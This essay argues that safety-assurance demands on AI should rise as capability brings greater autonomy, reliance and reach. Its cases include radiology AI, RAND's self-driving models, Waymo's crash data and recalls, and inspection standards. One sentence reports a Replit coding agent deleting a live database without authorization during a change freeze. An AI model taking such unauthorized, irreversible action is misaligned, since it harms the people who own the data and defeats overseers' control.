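# Why assurance requirements should rise with AI capability instead of falling at human parity

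## What assurance is and what human parity leaves open

In safety engineering, assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators expect it from the makers of aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices, and increasingly from the makers of AI. An assurance requirement is anything a developer or operator must show or do, before and during use, to justify that confidence.

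Rules for AI often use human performance as a benchmark. Human parity is the point at which a system does a defined task at least as well as a stated human reference, such as an average driver or a qualified radiologist. Treating parity as the bar naturally suggests that scrutiny can ease once a system reaches it. The opposing argument is that demands on a system should grow with its capability, because people give a more capable system more power, trust it more, use it more widely and check it less. Much of the disagreement depends on what "parity" and "requirement" mean.

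Chest X-rays are a convenient example because AI can read them in two different roles. As an adviser, the AI offers an opinion, and a radiologist still reads every film and signs every report. Working alone, the AI reports the films it classes as normal without anyone looking at them, and radiologists read only the rest. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure behind both roles: the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. UK law currently rules out the solo role because a human operator must sign each report, but the company Oxipit already holds a European certificate for it.

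### Assurance and the safety case

Definitions of assurance differ more in wording than in substance. *Fair by design* (2024) uses the phrase "justified confidence". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) refers to grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, and sets two limits. The system must be "operating within its defined scope", and the confidence must hold throughout the system's life. Under these limits, assurance for reading adults' X-rays at one hospital does not extend to children's X-rays, and it may lapse when the hospital buys new scanners.

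Assurance is usually presented as a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a UK defence standard in defining this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the more general "assurance case", in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by still smaller claims or by evidence, and the argument has to explain why each step holds.

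For the X-ray reader, the top claim might be that letting it clear normal adult films alone at a particular hospital is acceptably safe. The claims supporting it would be that the reader rarely misses a serious finding, that it works on the hospital's own machines and patients, and that somebody would notice if it got worse. A trial might support the claim about misses, but it would not show that somebody would notice a decline.

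A safety case can also be mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence of how well safety cases work as regulation, and that industries have mostly adopted them because they look sensible.

### Risk depends on the use

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). Neither can be determined from the software alone.

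Suppose the X-ray AI misses 1 in every 100 films that show something serious. If it advises a radiologist who catches nine of every ten misses, 1 serious finding in 1,000 goes undetected. If the same AI works alone, 1 in 100 goes undetected, so a missed finding is ten times as likely even though the model hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and nine in ten is probably generous, since a film the AI misreads may well be hard for a person too. Severity also varies with the use, since a missed finding matters less in a patient who is due another scan next week than in one whom the hospital sends home for good.

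Capability is what a system can do under given conditions, regardless of what anyone permits or trusts it to do. Habli and colleagues complain that writers seldom define the word, and they borrow a similar definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report: the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. If a hospital ignored all of the AI's reports, the AI's capability would be the same.

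Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human approving or supervising each step. For example, it increases sharply when a hospital stops asking a radiologist to approve each normal report.

Control authority is narrower. It is a system's power to cause a consequential action before anyone can stop it. The term comes from military software safety. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a briefing on the US defence department's system-safety standard, lists the standard's grades of control. "Influential" software, near the bottom, gives an operator information for a decision. "Autonomous" software, at the top, controls potentially dangerous hardware with no assured chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in. Autonomy and control authority usually rise together, but not always. If the AI issues normal reports by itself but the hospital holds them for two days while a radiologist spot-checks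 a batch, the AI has a lot of autonomy and rather less control authority.

Reliance is how far people act on a system's output, or drop their own checks, because they expect the system to work. It can change even when the rules don't. If a tired radiologist glances at a film, sees that the AI has labelled it normal and signs off, the AI is close to being the only reader, even if its official role is to advise. Reliance can also be too low, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning. Habli and colleagues want the safety argument to address both errors.

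Reach is the number of people, places and decisions that one system or one software version affects. A radiologist's blind spot harms that radiologist's own patients, while a blind spot in software is present wherever the software is used. When one fault makes many copies fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Vara, a Berlin company, sells AI that reads mammograms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that one company document put the AI's use in Germany at over 150,000 screenings a month and another put it at over 250,000. These figures measure exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could cause harm.

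### What a parity result covers

Danish researchers tested a commercial AI tool on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients. The tool could exclude disease with equal or fewer critical misses than radiologists, according to *AI powered chest x ray analysis shows promise in clinical practice*. This is a useful parity result, but it covers only one task (excluding disease on a chest film), one human reference (radiologists) and one set of conditions. Those conditions included four Danish hospitals, one film per patient and a median age of 72, as reported in the Radiological Society of North America's *Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays*. The result may not hold if the task, the human reference or the conditions change.

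Even this task is poorly defined, because radiologists have no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, as Nash and colleagues point out. One study used the word only for films with no abnormal findings, including chronic changes, and called films with minor findings "unremarkable". Two tools can therefore both match radiologists at spotting normal films while sorting the films differently. An AI that matches radiologists at reading the image may also fall well short of them at reporting, since a report in the UK sense includes what the image means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan even if the film looks clear.

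Human parity also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that claims of "human level" depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people behind it, which is often small or chosen for convenience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing general mental abilities against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That sample is sensible for its purpose but wouldn't work for radiology, because almost nobody in it could read an X-ray. For radiology, Nash and colleagues propose that an AI working alone should be non-inferior to the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards. In statistics, non-inferior means no worse than the reference by more than a margin that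 the researchers choose beforehand, so a system can achieve "parity" and still be slightly worse.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks developers who compare an AI with people to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Without those details, a reader cannot tell what level of human performance the AI has equalled.

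Changes in conditions matter most when they go unnoticed. The share of chest X-rays that show disease ranges from 1% to 20% in the studies that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* draws on. Given 100,000 films, an AI that catches 99% of diseased ones would miss 10 patients where 1% of films show disease and 200 where 20% do. This assumes the 99% holds in both places, which also needs to be checked.

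An AI's role can change too. In September 2026, Vara announced a certificate that lets its AI clear normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The main study behind the certificate covered 463,094 women, and radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. But The Next Web noted that the AI was advising those radiologists, so the study is good evidence about a radiologist and an AI together but only indirect evidence about the AI alone.

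An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. Nash and colleagues mention studies in which AI was less sensitive for patients from minority ethnic groups. A system could match radiologists on average across a hospital and still perform worse than they do for some patients.

### Four kinds of requirement

People who argue about whether assurance requirements should rise or fall often mean different things by "requirements". The term can refer to the tolerable failure rate, how rigorous the evidence must be, how intensive continuing oversight must be, or the conditions a system must meet before it is used.

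The tolerable failure rate, or safety target, is how often a system may fail in a given way. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires that must identify 95% of the active fires it photographs and raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. So one system can have a fixed target for misses and a parity target for false alarms. Reducing one kind of failure can also increase the other. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which developers tuned X-ray AI for solo use until it caught more than 99% of abnormal films. At that setting it recognised only 28% to 67% of normal films, so the other 33% to 72% still went to radiologists.

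Rigour of evidence is about how sure anyone can be that the system meets the target. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases tend to make yes-or-no claims, such as that a deployment poses no unacceptable risk, without establishing how much confidence a decision-maker should have in them. Bloomfield and Rushby treat that confidence as a probability separate from the failure rate. Suppose two hospitals both say their AI misses at most 1 serious finding in 200, but one checked it on a few hundred old films, while the other had outside radiologists re-read two years of its output. The second hospital has much stronger evidence that its AI meets the target.

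Continuing oversight is what people do to check the system once it is running. It must be rethought when the AI reads alone, because radiology departments normally catch errors by auditing discrepancies between readings, and Nash and colleagues observe that those audits are lost when the radiologists are removed. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the AI has called normal. Vara's monitoring software tracks cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and switches the site back to full human reading if the rates move outside set limits.

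Conditions for entering use can be a licence, a review before sale, a change in the law or a signature. One example is the UK rule that a human must sign each report.

Requirements for entering the market and for oversight afterward can move in opposite directions. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a petition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology AI. Makers of several types of radiology software must notify the FDA before selling a new product and show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Harrison.ai wanted an exemption for makers who already had such a clearance, provided they ran a "robust post-market plan". The exemption would have made entry easier and, at least on paper, increased continuing oversight.

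In April 2026 the FDA denied the petition to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency objected that manufacturers would have decided for themselves what their plans needed to contain. It also doubted that radiologists would readily spot errors, since the true diagnosis is often unknown when the AI gives its answer. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency cited the limits of monitoring after sale. Whether the petition would have raised or lowered requirements depends on which requirements are meant.

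### The thesis and its rival

The thesis is that assurance requirements should rise when greater capability leads people to give a system more control authority, rely on it more or extend its reach. The tolerable failure rate per use should be lower than it was in the system's smaller role, and the evidence behind it should be more rigorous.

Under the thesis, stricter requirements depend on a system taking on a larger role. A hospital that swaps in a better X-ray model needs no extra assurance if its radiologists still read every film as carefully as before. Stricter requirements are just as warranted if a hospital hands its normal films to a mediocre model because it is cheap, though capability had little to do with that decision. Capability matters here because it may lead to larger roles, and whether it does is an empirical question. The thesis also doesn't settle what oversight should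 continue or what conditions a system should meet before it enters use. Someone could hold it and still favour letting a new system into use early, on a small scale, with a radiologist overseeing it.

Hardly anyone disputes that requirements should follow risk. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the AI Act, states the principle that the higher the risk of an application, the stricter the regulation. The disagreement is about what happens to risk, and so to the requirements, as systems get better. On the rival view, once a system does a task at least as well as the people who do it now, further requirements mostly keep a safer service from those who need it, so the requirements should ease.

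## The case for lighter requirements after parity

People who want requirements to ease at human parity make four main arguments: delay leads to deaths, human checks can worsen a system that outperforms humans, a good record justifies less inspection, and it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of the human it replaces, who performs worse. All four are partly right, but none supports easing every kind of requirement.

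### Delay costs lives

The best-known version of this argument comes from RAND, a US research institute. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared rules for when self-driving cars can go on sale. A permissive rule allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

The comparison uses a fairly simple model that estimates road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies the assumptions: how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how fast people will switch to self-driving cars, how safe those are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict how fast self-driving cars will spread or improve.

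RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios from a set of 500. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles by 2060. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer than in the first scenario.

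Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths in any scenario. In the short term, the permissive rule saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

Early sales produce this benefit mainly by giving people longer to switch to the cars and providing more driving data to improve them. Very little of it comes from the first cars being 10% safer. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven a tenth of the miles that year, they would have saved roughly 370 lives. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have saved more than 26,000.

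The results of the two published scenarios depend heavily on the assumption about adoption. The cars that regulators hold back are nearly perfect by 2040, only five years after the others, but people start buying them 20 years later than the others. The assumption about learning is easier to dispute. RAND reasons that cars improve by driving on varied roads and in varied weather, and that small test fleets gather this experience slowly. Groves said in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that near-perfect cars might be "extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". If cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, waiting might cause few or no additional deaths. Kalra and Groves considered that case and found it implausible.

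Kalra thought the right threshold for putting the cars on sale was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She worried that a crash could set off a backlash that stopped the industry. The model leaves out hacking, as Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* points out, and a successful attack might affect many cars at once. Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

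This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection before a system enters use. It doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence, because the scenarios assume the 10% advantage. A regulator has to establish it, and Kalra told Transport Topics that nobody yet knew how to. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous than human drivers, selling them early would add deaths from the start. The argument also doesn't justify less oversight after launch, since crashes lead to safer cars only if somebody records them and fixes the causes.

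Outside driving, the argument may not depend on the learning assumption. The UK's backlog of X-ray reports is a reason to use a competent AI soon, even if it never improves.

### Human checks can make a better system worse

The usual safeguard for an AI system is a person who approves its decisions. If the AI is better than the person, that approval may do harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A negative value means the combination did worse than whatever it was compared with.

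On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Combining them produced a gain when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, four percentage points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

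The kind of task mattered too. Combinations performed worse when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to perform better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Approving an AI's decision is much closer to choosing from fixed options.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but extraction errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier result so closely.

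So a hospital whose AI reads films better than its radiologists could get worse results by having them approve every report. But one reason for caution is that most of these studies measured average performance, while a safety check may exist to catch rare disasters. Suppose an AI reading 10,000 films alone makes 200 mistakes, 10 of them dangerous. When a radiologist has to approve its reports, the pair makes 300 mistakes, but only 4 are dangerous. If one dangerous mistake is as bad as 100 minor ones, the AI alone does harm equivalent to 1,190 minor mistakes and the pair only 696. These figures are invented, but Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and recommend measures that weigh errors by how much harm they do.

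The other reason is that the experiments tested a particular kind of oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The results are therefore little evidence about auditing a sample of cases, having the power to switch a system off, or giving people and AI separate parts of a job. Only three experiments in that analysis assigned the parts in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the labour was associated with better results, though the analysis presents this as a hypothesis to test.

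Removing the human also requires evidence that researchers rarely collect. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone. A hospital that has tested only radiologists and AI together can't tell whether the radiologists improve the results.

### A good record justifies less inspection

Manufacturers and their customers have long had formal rules for inspecting less when quality is good. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch, or "lot", and rejects the lot if the sample contains too many defects. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality level (AQL), the worst average defect rate that still counts as satisfactory. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has three grades of inspection and rules for switching between them. The civilian standards ANSI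 Z1.4 and ISO 2859 work in much the same way.

| Switch | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass, their samples contain few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails or passes only narrowly, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions warrant it |

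Producers struggle to qualify for reduced inspection and can easily lose it. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D* reproduces the defect limits from an earlier version of the standard. With an acceptable quality level (AQL) of 1%, a producer whose last ten samples totaled 1,250 items could have at most 8 defective items and still qualify. A 1% defect rate would give 12 or 13, so merely acceptable quality was not enough. Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, thought the switching rules were too severe on producers whose goods were acceptable.

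Under ISO 2859-1, a producer needs a running score of at least 30 to qualify for reduced inspection, which ends if a single lot fails, as a chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows. The standard's latest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also allows inspectors to skip some lots. It describes lighter inspection as an incentive for consistently good quality, and AI developers with good records would like a similar arrangement.

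The logic is sound as long as past lots are a guide to future ones, and the standards set conditions to ensure that they are. The 2026 edition is for goods from one producer using one production process. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), a companion standard on skipping lots, requires a stable design and a supplier that has made no change likely to harm quality. ISO (2020) provides separate sampling plans for isolated lots because they don't follow a series of earlier lots.

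The standards also require caution with dangerous faults. The Department of Defense defines a critical defect as one likely to make a product hazardous to people or to stop a major item such as an aircraft from doing its job. The 2005 ISO standard doesn't allow inspectors to skip any lot of a product with a critical class of defect. The Department of Defense's sampling plans only work for AQLs of 0.01% (one defect in 10,000) or higher, so they were never a method for showing that a fatal failure happens only once in many millions of uses.

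For AI, the use has to stay fixed as well as the product. A bolt that meets its specification may still be wrong for a heavier bridge, and inspecting more bolts won't reveal that. Similarly, a model's good record on adults' X-rays doesn't carry over to children's, even if the model is unchanged. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models with similar scores on ordinary test data behaved differently under tests that simulated real use. It also cites 2025 measurements in which AI agents almost always succeeded at tasks a person could finish in under four minutes, but failed at more than 90% of those that would take a person more than about four hours. Newer agents manage much longer tasks, but a record on short tasks is still weak evidence about long ones.

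Both the system and its setting can stay nearly fixed in medicine, where a model frozen by its maker may read the same kind of film from the same scanners. A hospital using such a model could reasonably audit fewer films after a good year and return to full auditing after a bad month or a software update. Vara's software already does something similar when it sends a site back to full human reading. Such stability is much less common for cars that receive regular updates and drive in new cities. It is probably least common for general-purpose models, because developers replace them frequently and users keep finding new uses for them.

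This is in tension with RAND's argument that early deployment is valuable because the cars keep changing. A car's record justifies lighter inspection only if the car doesn't change much, and after a software update, the record comes partly from older software. One possible solution is to inspect the developer's process for making and testing updates, as the 2005 ISO standard requires for suppliers. But the standard also requires a stable design.

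### Consistency between humans and machines

If the law lets an average person do a task, it seems arbitrary to forbid a machine that does it more safely. A missed cancer harms the patient just as much when a human misses it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made a similar argument about self-driving cars. It said that policy must take into account the actual record of human drivers, and that a strict federal policy might increase total deaths by slowing the technology down.

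This argument depends on a fair human baseline. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the difficulty of finding one among the problems with "safer than a human driver" as a test. The average crash rate includes impaired drivers. Suppose they cover 5% of miles and cause 30 of every 100 crashes. The other drivers then cause 70 crashes over 95% of the miles, so they would cause about 74 if they drove all of them. A car that is 10% better than average would cause 90 over the same distance, making it much safer than an impaired driver but more dangerous than a sober one. These shares are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a few people cause much of the harm.

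Koopman and Widen also warn that total risk can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 30 and 50. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but ten more pedestrians, who never chose to use the technology, would die. Someone who cares only about total deaths would accept this, but many regulators would object, and they would object just as much if a change in human driving had the same effect.

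A single human is also a poor comparison for software that does the work of thousands, because total harm can grow with use. Society already asks more of people with wider influence. For example, a doctor who writes the guidelines for a whole hospital usually faces more review than one who treats a single patient. Applied consistently, the principle therefore supports equal demands for equal roles, but not for a machine whose role is much larger.

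### What the thesis must concede

If a machine takes over exactly the role a person had, with no greater reach or power and no shift of risk onto other people, the thesis gives no reason to demand a lower failure rate from it. Supporters of rising requirements must be able to point to something that has increased, not just to the fact that a machine now does the job.

They should also accept less step-by-step human approval where it adds nothing. This is more justified if reviewers grow less attentive as the AI improves. But removing approval gives the system more autonomy and usually more control authority, so the evidence that it works alone has to be stronger than the evidence that it worked as an adviser.

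Li and colleagues offer a formula for how far apart checks can be. Suppose each step in a task is correct with probability *p*, provided the earlier steps were, and the chance of getting through a whole stretch without error has to be at least *t*. The longest stretch allowed between checks is then

*L* = ln *t* / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, someone or something must check the work every 13 steps. Raising *p* to 0.99 extends the interval to 68 steps, which illustrates the case for lighter oversight. But if the better system also gets a more consequential job, and *t* rises to 0.9, the interval shrinks to 10 steps, so the better system needs more frequent checks than the worse one did.

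Li and colleagues would automate routine checks after validating them, while people keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals. They would also require checks before any irreversible action, however well the system has done so far. One of their examples is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorization during a freeze on changes.

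## How a safer system can cause more total harm

A system can fail less often and still do more harm in total if people use it far more or give it more dangerous work. The expected harm over a period such as a year is

*H* = *p* × *n* × *s*

where *p* is the failure rate per use, *n* is exposure (here, the number of uses) and *s* is the average harm per failure. Suppose an upgrade divides the failure rate by *a*, while exposure and harm per failure together grow by a factor of *b*. Total harm is then *b*/*a* times what it was, so it rises whenever *b* is larger than *a*.

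If an AI tool answers 100,000 customer requests a year and gets 1 in 1,000 badly wrong, it fails 100 times. If the next version gets only 1 in 10,000 badly wrong, but businesses send it 2 million requests a year because it is more reliable, it fails 200 times. The new version is ten times safer per use but does twice the total harm. To get back to 100 failures, it would need an error rate of 1 in 20,000. If businesses also let it issue refunds instead of just drafting replies, and the average failure then does five times as much harm, it would need an error rate of 1 in 100,000 to do no more harm than the first version.

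This arithmetic is the basis for the claim that the tolerable failure rate per use should fall as a system's role grows. But it assumes that total harm should stay the same, which isn't obvious. People probably used to handle many of the extra 1.9 million requests, and they also made mistakes.

### Replacing a more dangerous driver

When each new use of a system replaces a human who fails more often, total harm falls even as the system's own share of it grows. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is an example. According to its published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over the whole distance, they had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had.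 Waymo's count includes every injury crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had also reported an 82% reduction, with 707 fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles, which implies that its vehicles had about 155. Between March and June, Waymo's total rose by nearly 30, while the number of crashes avoided rose by 134. A regulator who tracked only Waymo's total would have seen the service become more harmful even though it was making the roads safer.

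The percentage has also barely changed since Waymo was much smaller. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crash types, cites an earlier study that found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo's total mileage has since grown 38-fold, and its injury crashes have probably risen roughly in proportion.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires from every operator. Waymo publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

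The human injury-crash rate is less certain because it relies on police reports, which miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Waymo adjusts the rate upward to compensate, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate, so the adjustment can't explain most of the gap. Robotaxis also have nobody inside to hurt when they are on their way to a customer, but that can't explain the gap either. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was also 82% lower.

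The benchmark is also an average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The nearest substitute may be a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, who make fewer claims than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

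Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for deaths to be compared separately. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected. There is also no sign of the problem Koopman and Widen warned about, in which total risk falls but pedestrians' risk rises. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

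On this evidence, the objection holds for ordinary city driving. A rule that capped Waymo's total injury crashes would have kept people in more dangerous cars. But the objection holds only if the new use replaces human use, the system outperforms humans at the particular task it takes over, and average harm is the right measure.

### Use that replaces nobody

Suppose a share *r* of a robotaxi service's miles replaces human driving, and the rest are miles that nobody would otherwise have driven. The service then reduces injury crashes only if *r* exceeds its injury crash rate divided by the human rate. For Waymo, that threshold is 0.67/3.77, or about 18%.

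Waymo makes a similar calculation in response to concerns about extra traffic. It says its service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising overall mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The figure is roughly right as a share of Waymo's own miles, since the service would add injury crashes if more than 82% of those miles replaced no other driving. It is wrong as a figure for the growth of all traffic, because every million miles that replace no other driving add 0.67 expected injury crashes, however much other traffic there is.

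Robotaxis add some miles by driving empty between customers. Suppose a robotaxi replaces a private car on a five-mile trip and drives three more miles empty. At Waymo's rates, a million such trips would cause about 5.4 injury crashes instead of 18.9, a reduction of 72% per trip, compared with 82% per mile. The three empty miles are an invented figure, but the example shows that the benefit per trip can be smaller than the benefit per mile and still be large.

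Other miles come from people who couldn't travel alone before. Waymo now lets teenagers aged 13 to 17 ride alone in Nashville, and a Texas organisation of blind people welcomed its opening in Houston. A teenager's ride might replace a parent's drive there and back, and so probably prevent harm. It might also replace a bus ride, or be a trip that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In the last two cases, the crash rate of human car drivers is irrelevant, and the value of the trip has to justify the added risk. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it will usually do so easily. The risk would be harder to justify if the system failed more often, or if its failures mostly hurt people who get nothing from it.

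### Moving into harder tasks

The human benchmark in Waymo's safety data excludes freeways because Waymo's cars had driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and within six months it had a problem with roadworks.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active roadworks. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and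 recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human. By 29 June, every driverless car had new software.

The new software didn't solve the problem. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars were in 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also issued another recall, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

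The 11 incidents show that a system can drive far better than people on city streets and still make a dangerous error, rare among human drivers, on another kind of road. None of them caused a collision or an injury, so they aren't evidence that Waymo drives worse than people on freeways. Two terms in the formula change on a freeway. Harm per failure is larger, because the cars move faster and the people in their way may be construction workers on foot. The human failure rate that Waymo has to beat is lower, because people crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets.

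A system that moves into a harder task may still do less harm than the people it replaces, but somebody has to compare them again on that task. California's response followed this logic by withdrawing permission for freeways while letting Waymo's service on city streets continue.

### Failing together

The formula for *H* gives an average, and two fleets with the same average can affect a city's residents very differently. Suppose a city has *N* robotaxis, each with a probability *p* of stalling on a given day, and each stall does harm *s*.

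If each of *N* cars has probability *p* of stalling on a given day, and each stall causes harm *s*, the average harm per day is *Nps*. When the cars fail independently, the variance, which measures how widely results spread around their average, is *Np*(1 − *p*)*s*². When one fault stalls either all the cars or none of them, the harm is *Ns* with probability *p* and otherwise zero. The average is still *Nps*, but the variance is *N*²*p*(1 − *p*)*s*², which is *N* times as large.

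If each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day, the fleet whose cars stall independently has about one stalled car a day, and more than five only about once in five years. In the other fleet, every car stalls on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days, and none stall on the other days. Both fleets average one stall per car every 1,000 days, so a rule that capped the failure rate per car would treat them as equally safe.

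Real fleets fall in between. If the failures of any two cars have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always fail together, the variance is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times that of the independent fleet. For 1,000 cars, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

If 1,000 cars stall on the same day, they usually do more harm than 1,000 stalls spread over three years, so the timing matters even to someone who cares only about total harm. A city can easily tow one car, but a thousand stalled cars would block the tow trucks. Harm per failure therefore grows with the number of simultaneous failures, and a formula that treats *s* as fixed underestimates the total.

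Thousands of cars can share a single software fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this one event led to the recall of 3,791 cars, all of which were estimated to have the fault.

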